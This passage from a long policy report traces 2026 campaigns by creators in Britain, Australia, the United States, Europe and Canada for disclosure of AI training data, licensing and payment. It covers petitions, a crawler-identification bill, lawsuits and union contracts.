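California's law came into force in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary of datasets". They must describe the sources or owners of the datasets and state whether any of the data is under copyright and whether they bought or licensed it. The law has no specific rules on crawlers. It is of little use to the novelist to learn that a model was trained on copyright works, because nearly every large model was. Information about licensing is more useful, but it describes a whole dataset and might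 not show whether anyone had licensed her book.

Both laws apply to companies that offer their AI systems in those markets, even if the training took place elsewhere, and creators in Britain can read the disclosures. A British copy of the European rule would therefore give them little new information, although a British regulator could enforce it. Several AI companies favoured close alignment with the European Union so that they would have fewer sets of rules to follow. Many creative organisations expected the European summaries to be ineffective, but they responded to the consultation before the final template appeared.

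### The petition

Edward Phelan's petition asked for more than either foreign law provides. Developers would have to disclose the copyright works they had used "in enough detail for creators to identify use of their work", so that creators could take action against infringement, sell licences and get a fair price. The wording would rule out a general summary, but it did not specify whether developers should publish a full list or answer individual requests. Phelan also wrote that the petition "isn't about rejecting technology".

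An earlier version of the petition with the same title was submitted on 24 March, six days after the government's copyright report, and rejected as a duplicate on 22 April, according to a petition-tracking site's record of Phelan's text. Phelan's petition opened a week later. By about 10 June it had 2,576 signatures, and another tracking site predicted a final total of 7,203.

The petition's institutional support was much more impressive. The Creators' Rights Alliance backed it on behalf of 21 organisations with more than 500,000 members in total. The Society of Authors, the Association of Photographers, the Writers' Guild of Great Britain and the British Equity Collecting Society (BECS) all promoted it. BECS's *Petition to protect creators rights* described the Independent Society of Musicians as the petition's leader.

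### We Are Better Than This

In June the children's book illustrators Chris Haughton, Momoko Abe, Ged Adamson, Simona Ciraolo and Benji Davies launched We Are Better Than This, a campaign that directed the public to the same petition. The actor Miriam Margolyes narrated their short film, and the Association of Illustrators and the Society of Authors supported the campaign. Stash's *Standing Up to Creative Theft With We are Better Than This* reported that the animation director Joseph Clark and his colleagues at Oh Studio had also made work for the campaign.

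The founders wanted to reach people who had never thought about copyright. On their website, We Are Better Than This, they asked supporters to "stand up for creativity and children's futures against big tech". Haughton accused the government in *We Are Better Than This* of "handing all our work to Big Tech". Davies objected more specifically to the use of artists' work "without permission or payment", and said the campaign was not against technology.

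The campaign had raised just under £1,000 of its initial £20,000 target when downthetubes published *Children’s Authors, Illustrators, rally against AI*. The founders planned to spend donations on printing, the website and administration. They asked supporters to sign up for news and sign the petition, but did not draft a law.

Disclosure can't resolve all of the illustrators' complaints. According to Publishers Weekly, *Brave New World?* had mentioned Haughton in connection with AI models that imitate the styles of well-known authors and illustrators. A disclosure law might confirm that a company had trained on his books, but copyright still wouldn't protect his style.

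### A bill against anonymous crawlers

News publishers sought a narrower form of disclosure. On 17 June the Conservative MP Damian Hinds presented the Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill, which the News Media Association supported. The bill would require anyone using a bot to copy material systematically from British websites to declare their identity and purpose. It would also provide for a register of operators (UK Parliament, 2026).

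The bill dealt with a weakness in robots.txt, the file that websites use to turn crawlers away. Tobitt (2026) reported in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* that some crawlers pose as human readers and others as search engine crawlers, which website owners probably want to admit.

The statistics in support of the bill were less solid. InPublishing's *New bill targets anonymous bots that target UK websites* reported the News Media Association's claim that bots now produced more web traffic than people, but Fastly, a company that helps websites handle traffic, put bots' share at 49 per cent. The 99 per cent of bot traffic described as "unwanted or unverifiable" included both harmful bots and any that a website couldn't identify. The estimate that trade in copied web content was worth $1 billion came from a media consultant who cited another company's data.

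Hinds called his proposal basic transparency and said it would not regulate AI models. This made it easier to support than a requirement to list every work in a training set, and publishers argued it would put very little burden on honest operators. But the operators it would be most useful to identify are the least likely to register. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said in Out-Law's *New UK bill seeks to address AI copyright issues* that it would still be difficult to trace the people behind a bot and take action against them in other countries. Her colleague Cerys Wyn Davies thought only clearer copyright law and workable licensing could deal with the effects of the copying.

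A register could still help, because a website might choose to admit only registered bots. But the site would also need a technical way to tell unregistered bots from human readers, which a register can't provide. New York's legislature had passed a bill that went further on enforcement, and in June it was awaiting the governor's signature. It would let news organisations demand that service providers identify the operator of a disguised crawler, and sue for damages.

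Hinds was able to introduce his bill because he won a place in a ballot that gives a few backbench MPs priority for debates. Such bills rarely pass if the government opposes them or gives them no time. Tobitt thought this one was unlikely to become law without ministers' support but might influence other legislation. In the Liphook Herald's *MP launches bid to protect local journalism from AI bots*, Hinds said that the bill "would not solve every challenge facing local journalism". The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 16 October.

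Publishers kept up the pressure over the summer. *Anonymous bots are stealing from British businesses* (2026), an opinion piece published by PoliticsHome on 27 August, compared the bots to unmarked vans whose drivers empty a warehouse and sell the goods. The comparison fits the bots' anonymity, but copying an article doesn't remove it from the publisher's site. The publisher loses money if readers get the information from a chatbot instead of visiting the site.

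### The roundtable of 23 June

Proposals for disclosure and crawler identification rest on the assumption that rightsholders can use the information to get paid. On 23 June an all-party parliamentary group on data and new technologies discussed what else rightsholders might need. Daniel Zeichner, a Labour MP, chaired the meeting, and Policy Connect, a think tank that works with such groups, organised it. The participants included academics and people from the media and creative industries.

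They agreed that copyright rules alone could not deal with the effects of AI on creative work. They wanted a wider policy that accounted for differences between music, photography, publishing and journalism. Several asked for studies of levies, collective licensing and legally required payments.

The group also discussed "assurance", which generally means independent checks that a system meets agreed standards. Assurance for training data would resemble the Lords committee's idea of confidential disclosure to a regulator, but it could also replace a legal duty.

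Other suggestions for MPs and peers included public investment in British AI systems and research into tools that trace how AI uses creative work.

### Appeals to Andy Burnham

On 28 June campaigners wrote to Andy Burnham, who had just won a parliamentary seat in Makerfield and would become prime minister on 20 July. In openletter.earth's *Open letter to Andy Burnham* (2026), they told him to "ditch Labour's disastrous stance on AI" and accused Keir Starmer's government of siding with technology companies and ignoring what they called the "mass theft" of creative work. The first signatory was Graham Lovelace, who edits the newsletter Charting Gen AI.

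The letter asked Burnham to meet creators' groups, listen to their concerns and adopt a new technology policy that protected the creative industries. The meeting was the most specific request, and he could have granted it without changing policy. The letter criticised ministers for refusing to let creators find out whether companies had trained AI on their work. It referred Burnham to the Lords committee's March report and to *Brave New World?*, but did not ask him to promise a disclosure law.

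The letter eventually had 728 signatures, of which the site had verified 669. It already had 718 by late July, according to an earlier copy on openletter.earth (2026), so hardly anyone signed after Burnham took office. The signatories included Haughton, Davies and the novelist Eoin Colfer, as well as a comic-shop owner and a retired engineer. One technology executive is listed twice, once for each of his organisations. The letter was a useful statement of support from well-known names, but far fewer people signed it than had put their names to the empty book in March.

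In July, after Burnham had become prime minister, three influential intellectual property lawyers made a similar appeal in World IP Review's *Are you listening, Prime Minister?*, warning that the country's success depended on getting AI regulation right quickly. Burnham had given an AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the Cabinet for the first time, but the publication noted that the announcement did not mention intellectual property.

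Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, appealed to Andy Burnham on 17 August in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026). She praised him for moving to cut business rates for music venues and urged him to read her committee's conclusions, which include compulsory disclosure by large developers. The playwright Jack Thorne, president of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, also called for urgent action from the new prime minister in a speech at London's Southbank Centre, according to the guild's *Writers and AI*.

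### The government's reply and the final count

Phelan's petition had 9,758 signatures on 7 August, according to Millicent Stephenson's *Less than 250 signatures still needed to protect creators’ rights* (2026), which asked readers abroad, who could not sign, to share the link. The petition reached 10,000 in the second week of August and had 10,463 by late August, when the government replied.

In their reply of 27 August, ministers left open whether to impose a legal duty. They said that greater transparency could help rightsholders assert their rights, and that they were considering what creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. They would examine this in their review of creators' control over their works, announced in March. The review would also help them decide "whether there is an appropriate role for government", including a duty of the kind Phelan proposed.

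In March the government had promised only to develop best practice on disclosure and watch what other countries did. Now it said it would consider a specific legal duty, which was a small step forward. But it gave no date for a decision, and it repeated that any change to copyright law would have to work for both industries and the wider economy. Creators and developers had already disagreed for more than a year about how much detail was reasonable.

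Anti Copying In Design (ACID), which represents designers, used the reply to ask for more signatures. In ACID's *Government responds to petition on AI to protect creators’ rights*, its chairman, Dids Macdonald, called 10,000 signatures a "massive" milestone but "not enough". The petition closed on 29 October with 14,048 signatures, nearly 86,000 short of the threshold at which MPs would have considered it for a debate. Parliament's page for the petition lists no debate.

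### Why so few people signed

Even if every signatory belonged to one of the Creators' Rights Alliance's organisations, fewer than 3 per cent of their 500,000 members would have signed. The share could be slightly higher, because some people belong to more than one organisation. An organisation's officers can endorse a petition after a short discussion, but each member has to open the email, agree with the demand and confirm their signature.

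The organisations' support made a large difference. In 2025 Ed Newton-Rex, the organiser of the silent album, started a petition with almost the same aim. *Require AI companies to publish their training data* (Newton-Rex, 2025) got 59 signatures in six months. *Ban training generative AI with creative works without artists' consent* (Brain, 2025) had 171 at one count while it was still open. The 14,048 signatures were a good result by comparison.

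The timing also suggests that promotion brought in signatures. Phelan's petition gained about 60 signatures a day until early June, about 120 a day from then until 7 August, and about 50 a day after that until it closed. The fastest period began around the time the illustrators launched their campaign and ended shortly before the petition qualified for a government reply. At 50 a day, it would have needed almost five more years to reach 100,000 signatures, so supporters had little reason to keep promoting it.

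The demand was probably a bigger problem. A novelist who signs has to hope that Parliament passes a law, a developer lists her book among its training data, she can use the listing to get a licence, and the fee is worth having. An illustrator who has lost book cover work to an image generator may not see how a list would bring it back. A petition to ban AI from creating images, video and audio altogether had 11,863 signatures while it was still open, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ban AI companies from using music streaming to train AI*. One petition can't prove that people prefer a ban, but it is easier to see how a ban would help an illustrator.

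The government's consultation received 11,520 responses, the empty book carried nearly 10,000 names and the petition got 14,048 signatures. Different people may have taken part each time, and the book was only for authors, but judging by these figures, the campaign could usually mobilise about 10,000 to 15,000 creators and supporters. That was enough to dominate a government consultation, where few other people respond, but far too few for a petition to force a debate.

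## Campaigns in Australia, the United States and Europe, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, announced that the government would not introduce a text and data mining exception, a promise British campaigners were still asking for a year later. She said there were "no plans to weaken copyright protections when it comes to AI", as quoted in MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*. Eight months later, musicians and authors travelled to Parliament House in Canberra to ask ministers to keep the promise. By September 2026 the government was privately consulting on plans to let AI companies train on Australian work by default.

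### Australia refuses an exception

The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, had proposed a copyright exception for AI in August 2025, according to Complete Music Update's *Australian government blocks potential AI copyright exception* (2025). The arts magazine Limelight reported that the Tech Council of Australia, the Business Council and several global technology companies had also lobbied for looser rules.

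Rowland's refusal was firmer than anything British ministers offered in March 2026, but it only preserved the existing law. Australian copyright law, like British law, mainly governs copying inside the country, so companies could still train on Australian songs abroad. The Australian government also kept discussing reform, and its advisory group on copyright and AI met to examine paid collective licensing, according to Mallesons' *Creators first?* (2025).

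The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance, a union whose members include journalists and actors, counted the refusal as a success for its Stop AI Theft campaign. The campaign asked artists to sign a letter to six technology companies, demanding payment for future use of their work and compensation for past use. Global Voices (2026) reported that in 2024 the union had asked a Senate committee for payment, disclosure and the power to opt out of training. Two years later, Australian creators' organisations were fighting a proposed opt-out. Once the government has confirmed that companies need permission, an opt-out looks like a loss, even to someone who would have welcomed it when companies were taking their work without asking.

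### The delegation to Canberra

APRA AMCOS, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, led the delegation that met Tony Burke, the arts minister, on 1 July 2026. The delegation included the singers Mark Seymour and Mahalia Barnes, the composer William Barton and the writers Anna Funder and Andy Griffiths. ArtistDirect's *Australian Creatives Rally at Parliament House to Push AI Licensing Reforms* (2026) also lists representatives of record labels, book publishers, screenwriters, artists' managers and television companies. As in Britain, creators were asking for the same thing as the businesses that buy their rights.

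They published an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures. That is half as many as Edward Phelan's petition got in Britain, which has well over twice Australia's population. The signatories wrote that AI companies had used their work "without asking us and without paying us" and now wanted "a free-for-all for our labour and intellectual property".

The letter's signatories also objected to absorbing the legal liability of technology companies "before they float on the stock market". A week later, So (2026) reported in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* that Anthropic wanted to be able to train its models legally in Australia before its own listing.

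The delegation's demands were mostly defensive. Annabelle Herd, who runs the record industry's trade body ARIA, wanted ministers to stand by their October refusal and leave licensing to the market. Dean Ormston, the chief executive of APRA AMCOS, wanted AI companies to negotiate. The delegation also wanted the government to enforce the existing law, which is difficult because copyright owners normally have to bring their own cases. Ministers could make suing cheaper or help people find out what companies had copied, but they couldn't simply charge the AI companies for copying.

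In AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026), Ormston said the major platforms had "not come to the table. Not once". APRA AMCOS later told a parliamentary inquiry that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. This may be true of music, but not of all copyright material, because OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp covered several Australian newspapers. Still, if companies can train abroad, a refusal to change the law gives them little reason to seek licences.

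Leah Flanagan, who directs APRA AMCOS's programmes for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander musicians, said that some of the recordings AI companies had allegedly used contain cultural knowledge, and that communities had never made them available for commercial use "by anyone, on any terms". Licensing might make this problem worse. The copyright in an old recording may belong to whoever made it, or may have expired, so an AI company could get a valid licence, or not need one, without the community's agreement. Flanagan therefore wanted specific rules for Indigenous cultural property, with First Nations communities having a central role in drafting them.

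### Data centres and a fund for artists

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia AI copyright fight* that AI firms including Anthropic were holding out the prospect of billions of dollars' worth of data centres in return for permission to train on Australian work, and that the governing Labor Party was split. AdNews (2026) reported in *Copyright move unlikely in Office of AI announcement* that Anthropic was also said to be offering a pool of money to pay for content, provided there was a simple way to make overall deals with owners.

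The fund deserves more credit than campaigners gave it. Like the levy academics proposed in Britain, it could pay a little-known songwriter whom no AI company would approach, though she might not be able to refuse the use of her work. Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors said the companies were offering "chump change".

The investment argument was weaker. The Tech Council estimated that AI could add up to A$115 billion a year to the Australian economy and create 200,000 jobs by 2030, but those figures cover the use of AI throughout the economy, and a bank in Melbourne can use a model trained in Texas. Companies were also investing in Australian data centres without a change in the law. By mid-September 2026, Anthropic had signed a deal to lease part of a proposed A$32 billion site in Queensland, where it was expected to run its models but not train them.

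Training centres might still have brought extra investment. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, reportedly said the company was not ready to discuss training in Australia while "the copyright barriers" remained. Ormston replied that investment "conditional on a country rewriting its [intellectual] property law is not investment". Such spending would be investment, though, and the government had to decide whether it was worth what creators would give up.

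### From Albanese's pledge to the leaked proposals

On 15 July, two weeks after the delegation's visit, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appeared to side with the creators. He said that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control" (AdNews, *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives*, 2026). He said this included control over the price, and he called anything less "theft", the word the campaigners use. Herd took this as a message to AI companies that "now is the time to get on with licensing" (Jenke, *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'*, 2026).

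On 15 September David Pocock, an independent senator, tabled confidential government proposals titled "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) described two options.

Under one proposal, a company that had made financial deals with enough rights companies could train AI on any Australian material that its owner had not digitally protected. For example, if a developer signed with three record labels and two publishers, and the government considered that enough, the developer could also use an illustrator's unprotected website, even though she was not part of any deal and would not necessarily be paid.

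Under the other option, extended collective licensing, AI companies would sign deals with collecting societies and similar bodies, which could license the work of people who had never joined them. The illustrator might get a share of the fee if the society could find her and had a fair way to divide the money. Under either option, she would have to protect her work digitally to keep it out.

Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal affairs spokeswoman, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". That fairly describes how it would work for the illustrator, though the British opt-out proposal of 2024 would have let companies train without paying anyone. The government could therefore just about argue that it had kept its promise of October 2025. It could hardly claim to be keeping Albanese's promise of July, because artists do not control the price of work that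 companies may use by default.

The leak prompted organisations abroad to object. On 19 October an international group of rightsholders' bodies wrote to Albanese that the proposals would reverse the normal rule by letting companies take work without permission. Their letter, published by News/Media Alliance (2026), also warned that the plan would destroy a growing market for voluntary licences. If APRA AMCOS was right that the big companies had not asked for licences in Australia, that market was presumably growing mostly elsewhere. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) sent Albanese a similar letter on 2 November, quoting his "theft" remark.

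Three authors, Funder, Charlotte Wood and Markus Zusak, made the case in person to Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in October (Sue, 2026, *Australian authors fight the watering down of copyright law for AI*). In November APRA AMCOS and its allies launched another campaign, Not Theirs to Take, with a petition, and asked supporters to write to their local MP.

Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, said the government's plans could make the country a copyright "tax haven" for AI companies, according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). Sims had helped design the News Media Bargaining Code, which pushed Google and Meta into paying Australian publishers for news. The code shows that a medium-sized country can get money from American technology companies, but such payments can be fragile.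 Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals.

### What the Australian committee recommended

The joint committee published its final report on 24 November. It recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators and rightsholders to get paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that do not comply. It also called for disclosure of training data and protection against AI-generated likenesses.

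Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, pointed out that the committee did not explain how the payments would work. If the words "in Australia" limit the scheme to local training, it would raise nothing from a model trained in America, and companies might avoid paying by continuing to train there. To raise much money, the government would have to charge for selling AI in Australia or make local training attractive enough for companies to move.

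In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), APRA AMCOS welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work. But Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reported that the music industry still opposed changing the law, and that the opposition now backed a new way to compensate artists. The opposition's support would matter if it lasts, because Labor has no Senate majority and needs votes from either the opposition or the Greens, who had also attacked the leaked plan.

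Australian creators may also go to court. On 20 November Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal noted a tension between this and the committee's approach. Under a payment scheme, companies could train on creators' work if they paid, whereas creators in a class action would argue that the training should not have happened without their consent. The government was still consulting and expected to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

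### Stealing Isn't Innovation

On 22 January 2026, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' and media organisations, launched Stealing Isn't Innovation, the biggest American publicity campaign of the year. It was directed at AI companies and the public, and IBTimes UK later cited it as part of a single movement against AI.

About 800 people had signed by the launch, according to *Hundreds of creatives warn against an AI slop future* (Sato, 2026), though other reports that day put the number at more than 700. They included the actors Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, the novelists George Saunders and Jodi Picoult, and the band R.E.M. There were far fewer signatories than the nearly 10,000 authors in Britain's empty book, but many more of them were famous outside their own field.

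The campaign bought advertisements, including a full spread in the *New York Times*, one of the coalition's partners. The Authors Guild told its members that creators had filled their social media accounts with images of static and that the same message had appeared at bus stations. The musicians' union magazine Allegro reproduced the launch text in *"Stealing Isn’t Innovation" campaign launches* (2026). In it, the signatories accused technology companies of copying "a massive amount of creative content online without authorization or payment" and called this "theft at a grand scale".

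Their main demand was that AI companies get licences before training on existing work. The campaign also wanted disclosure and payment, but did not call for a ban on AI, according to the radio station WSTW (2026). It argued that licensing was practical because several AI companies had already signed deals, as IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech’s Alleged AI Copyright Theft* (2026) reported. Those deals are good evidence that licensing is possible, but they don't prove that a company could license everything it now uses, since most are with large owners of well-organised material.

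The campaign reached national newspapers, but no licence or law is known to have resulted from it. Unlike British campaigners, its organisers had no government proposal to defeat and no ministerial deadline to work towards. An AI company could ignore the advertisement without having to explain why. The campaign may have made it a little harder for Congress to side with the companies, but this would be hard to measure.

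### American courts and Congress

American creators depend more on judges than British creators do. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, an expert explained that the United States had not reformed its copyright law to deal with AI and that courts were working out the limits of fair use case by case. The courts had decided only a few cases by then.

Two rulings by federal judges in San Francisco in June 2025 show that much of the law on AI training was still unsettled. William Alsup held that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that its permanent library of pirated copies was not. Two days later Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a case brought by a group of authors, mainly because they had not produced enough evidence of harm. He thought that training could often be unlawful if the resulting systems flooded the market with competing works.

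Judge Chhabria's reasoning could help creators with their complaint about lost work, which British copyright law mostly doesn't cover. When an American court decides whether copying was fair, it can consider whether AI-generated romance novels reduce sales of those written by people. Judge Alsup was unconvinced by the same argument. If other judges follow Chhabria, better evidence of lost work could win cases, though surveys in which people report their own losses probably wouldn't be enough.

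Anthropic settled the case before Alsup for $1.5 billion in September 2025, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books before lawyers' fees. The sum was so large because American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, without proof of loss, if the owner registered the copyright in time. At the top rate, Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. British law has no equivalent, so an author there generally has to show a loss or work out what a licence would have cost.

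The settlement compensated authors and publishers for piracy, and Alsup's ruling had left Anthropic free to train on books it bought and scanned. The settlement therefore did not establish that companies need consent for training. A British novelist could claim if her book was on the list, but many books were excluded because nobody had registered them in the United States. If a publisher also held rights, she would usually have to share the money, with a suggested half each for most trade books.

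Music companies used lawsuits to get licensing deals. In late 2025 Universal settled with the song generator Udio, and Warner settled with both Udio and its rival Suno. The agreements provided for new, licensed services. They show that lawsuits can create a market after requests have failed, at least for companies that can afford the lawyers. As with newspaper archives, what a musician gets depends on her contract with the label.

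Congress could still overrule the courts, in favour of either AI developers or creators. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House to protect training on copyright material. According to a call to join Stealing Isn't Innovation, relayed by script.ie (2026), some members of Congress were considering an exemption. Other members backed bills to help creators. The TRAIN Act would let creators find out whether a developer had used their work, and a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let them sue if it had done so without consent. The NO FAKES Act would give people a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness.

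### Hollywood's union contracts

Hollywood's unions could stop production, which gave them bargaining power that novelists and illustrators lack. The contracts that came up for renewal in 2026 contained rules on AI that writers and actors had won in 2023 after strikes of about five and four months respectively.

The Writers Guild of America had asked the studios to bar AI from writing or rewriting scripts and to stop anyone from training AI on its members' work. The studios at first offered only annual meetings about technology. The guild eventually got rules that prevent AI from reducing a writer's pay or credit. If a studio gives a writer an AI-generated draft to improve, the draft doesn't count as existing material, so the studio can't pay her the lower rate for a rewrite. It must tell her the draft came from AI, and it can't make her use AI herself.

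The guild did not get its ban on AI training, but the contract reserved the guild's right to argue that training AI on writers' scripts was unlawful. Equity's offer in Britain three years later also left training unresolved. In both cases, producers seem to have been more willing to accept rules on how they used AI in a production than to give up the option of training it on their archives.

In 2023 the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, got rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. If a producer scans an actor during a job and uses the replica for scenes she would have performed, the producer must pay her for the days the work would have taken. The terms also covered extras, whom Equity's later offer seems to leave out.

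Producers must also notify SAG-AFTRA and give it a chance to bargain over payment if they want to use an invented performer in place of a human actor. This rule would apply to the AI-generated general with a new face, who would probably fall outside Equity's clauses on replicas. But it does not let the union forbid the general, and an actor who never gets the part may receive none of the money.

SAG-AFTRA's members approved the successor to this contract in June 2026.

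### Europe and Canada

European creators have been subject since 2019 to the kind of opt-out that British campaigners defeated, so their organisations concentrated on changing how it works. In July 2025 a broad coalition of authors, performers and rightsholders complained that the European Union's new rules on AI, including its template for disclosing training data, did too little to protect their work. The copyright directive provides for a review of its rules from June 2026, which gave them another chance to seek changes.

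In 2025 the German MEP Axel Voss drafted a European Parliament report that called for payment to rightsholders and detailed disclosure. It also proposed that the law presume a company had used a work if the company did not meet its disclosure duties. Such a report puts pressure on the European Commission but has no legal force, because only the Commission can propose most new EU laws. Courts had also settled little. The expert who gave evidence at Westminster knew of only a handful of European cases on the directive's exceptions, and did not expect the EU's highest court to rule on one from Hungary before late 2026 or 2027.

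Animation workers took their complaint to employers in June 2025, when unions from several countries protested against generative AI at the Annecy animation festival in France, where studios sell and finance films. Animators rarely own the copyright in what they draw for a studio, so any fee for licensing their work to train AI would go to the studio that might replace them. An agreement on when studios may use AI would help them more than a stricter copyright law.

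The Writers' Union of Canada published a petition on 21 September 2026 asking for disclosure, a requirement to seek permission, and conditions for proper licensing and payment. The petition needed only 500 signatures to qualify for a government response, and the union has almost 3,000 members. It reached that threshold in just over 24 hours, according to the union's *Writers’ Union Petitions Parliament for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Phelan's petition in Britain took more than three months to reach the British threshold. The Canadian government responds only after an MP has presented the petition in the House of Commons.

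The campaigns differed most in whom they tried to persuade.

| Campaign | Target | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian creators | Government and Parliament | No exception, and licences for training | Exception refused in 2025; draft law expected in early 2027 |
| Stealing Isn't Innovation | AI companies and the public | Licences for training | Publicity, but no known concession |
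| American authors suing Anthropic | Federal court | Damages for copying | $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books |
| Hollywood writers and actors | Studios | Limits on AI at work | Rules on scripts and replicas from 2023, but no ban on training |
| European creators' groups | EU institutions | Payment and fuller disclosure | The opt-out remains |
| Writers' Union of Canada | Parliament | Disclosure, permission and payment | Enough signatures for a government response |

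Creators made their most definite gains through courts and employers, but only if they had a registered book or a union contract. Legislatures could help everyone else, but so far creators have mostly used them to block changes. Australia shows that even blocking changes takes constant work, because a government can refuse a copyright exception one year and consider something similar the next.

### Contacts between the national campaigns

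Some of these campaigns were directly linked. The Writers' Union of Canada described its petition as part of a "global movement" that had begun in Britain with the illustrators' campaign We Are Better Than This. Equity's trip to Los Angeles involved closer cooperation, since its delegates attended the negotiations. The letters to Albanese are evidence that rightsholders' organisations from several countries lobbied together.

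Campaigns also imitated one another across borders. The call relayed by script.ie urged American creators to follow the more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, who it said had "helped defeat a similar move in the U.K." That claim was premature, because British ministers had not yet published their decision in January 2026. But the call shows that the silent album had become an example for campaigners abroad. The music industry likewise wanted other governments to copy Australia's refusal of an exception, and Complete Music Update noted at the time that Britain was still considering one.

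There is less evidence of cooperation between ordinary creators than between the organisations that represent them. Trade bodies and unions have international federations, staff and travel budgets, while an illustrator in Leeds and one in Melbourne may not know about each other's campaigns, even though they face many of the same companies. Ormston accused AI firms of pressing governments to remove their duty to pay "one country at a time", and a company that can choose where to train has a reason to compare what each country offers.

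## September to December 2026: a new government, late consultations and new protests

British campaigners began the autumn of 2026 without knowing which minister was in charge of AI and copyright. Liz Kendall, who announced the March decision, had led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which shared responsibility for the subject with the culture department. When Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, he sacked Kendall and closed her department, according to Bristol Creative Industries' *Andy Burnham's new Cabinet* (2026). Lisa Nandy remained culture secretary.

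### A subject without a department

Burnham divided up the work of Kendall's department, which had existed for just over three years. According to the Institute for Government, science and innovation went to the business department, digital policy to Nandy's department, and AI to the Cabinet Office and a new office serving the prime minister.

The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), listed AI strategy under the Cabinet Office and online safety under Nandy, but did not mention copyright. The Intellectual Property Office, which handles copyright policy, had been part of Kendall's department, so creators couldn't tell from the fact sheet who would now decide on the law. A duty on AI companies to disclose their training data would affect AI strategy, the creative industries and copyright, so three departments might have to agree on it.

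Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had spoken for the government on intellectual property in May, according to World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. It was unclear whether he still did, and a little uncertain which department he belonged to. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, addressed her letter of 4 September, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), to him at both the Cabinet Office and the business department. When he wrote to another committee chair later that month, he used only the Cabinet Office's address.

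The new arrangement could eventually help performers, because Nandy was now responsible for both online safety and the creative industries, and a law against fake videos would involve both. The arrangement looked less promising for opponents of unlicensed training. The new AI taskforce in the prime minister's office was set up to pursue growth and improve public services, and the officials who knew the creative industries best worked elsewhere.

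In her letter, Onwurah questioned whether Matt Clifford, a former prime ministerial adviser on AI, should keep chairing a public research agency after taking a global lobbying role with Anthropic. She was concerned about a conflict of interest over research funding. Creators also had reason to care who advised the prime minister, because Clifford had written the government's 2025 plan for AI, which recommended loosening the rules on text and data mining.

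### Six questions for the creative industries minister

Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the Commons culture committee, said of the government's progress in September, "We are no further forward than we were two years ago" (Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society interview, *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026). That was a little harsh, since ministers had dropped the opt-out as their preferred policy, but they had not replaced it.

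On 13 October Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for the creative industries. She asked which part of the government was responsible for AI and copyright, how his department was making sure that the AI strategy took account of creators' interests, and what the government was doing for collective licensing. Her other three questions were about work that Kendall had promised in March.

Dinenage asked Murray for answers by 30 October, but no published reply is known. Other statements give some information about what happened to the March promises.

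| Promise made in March | Original date | Known position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation on digital replicas | Summer 2026 | Late; promised before the end of the year |
| Taskforce on labelling AI-generated content | Interim report in autumn 2026 | No interim report known |
| Review of creators' control over their works | None | No findings known; ministers said in August that it would look at best practice on disclosing training data |
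| Working group on independent creators | None | No findings known |

Seven months after the announcement, Dinenage asked what progress the government had made in "establishing" the labelling taskforce, so her committee apparently did not know whether it existed.

The copyright consultation of December 2024 lasted ten weeks, and ministers took almost 13 months after it closed to announce a decision. If they opened the delayed consultation on digital replicas in mid-December 2026 and worked at the same pace, they would decide in about March 2028, and Parliament would still have to pass a law. Ministers could move faster because digital replicas are a narrower subject, on which the two industries disagree less, but they showed no sign of urgency in the autumn.

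The government appointed its first Freelance Champions, a role the previous culture committee had called for. Their job is to support the industry's response to a review of working conditions and to sit on a joint forum with ministers. They could tell ministers about clients who demand AI rights in contracts, but they have no power over those clients or AI companies.

### "It is currently illegal"

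At the Labour Party conference in late September, Narayan said Britain had in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far exceed human abilities, because of its copyright law and its lack of the power supply and data centres needed to build one. "It is currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model", he said, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

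John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer can lawfully train on its own material or on works it has licensed. One that trains on unlicensed works in Britain risks being sued by their owners, but this is normally a civil matter, and officials will not shut down its computers. Buyers thought Narayan was really describing how hard and expensive it would be to get permission for enough material.

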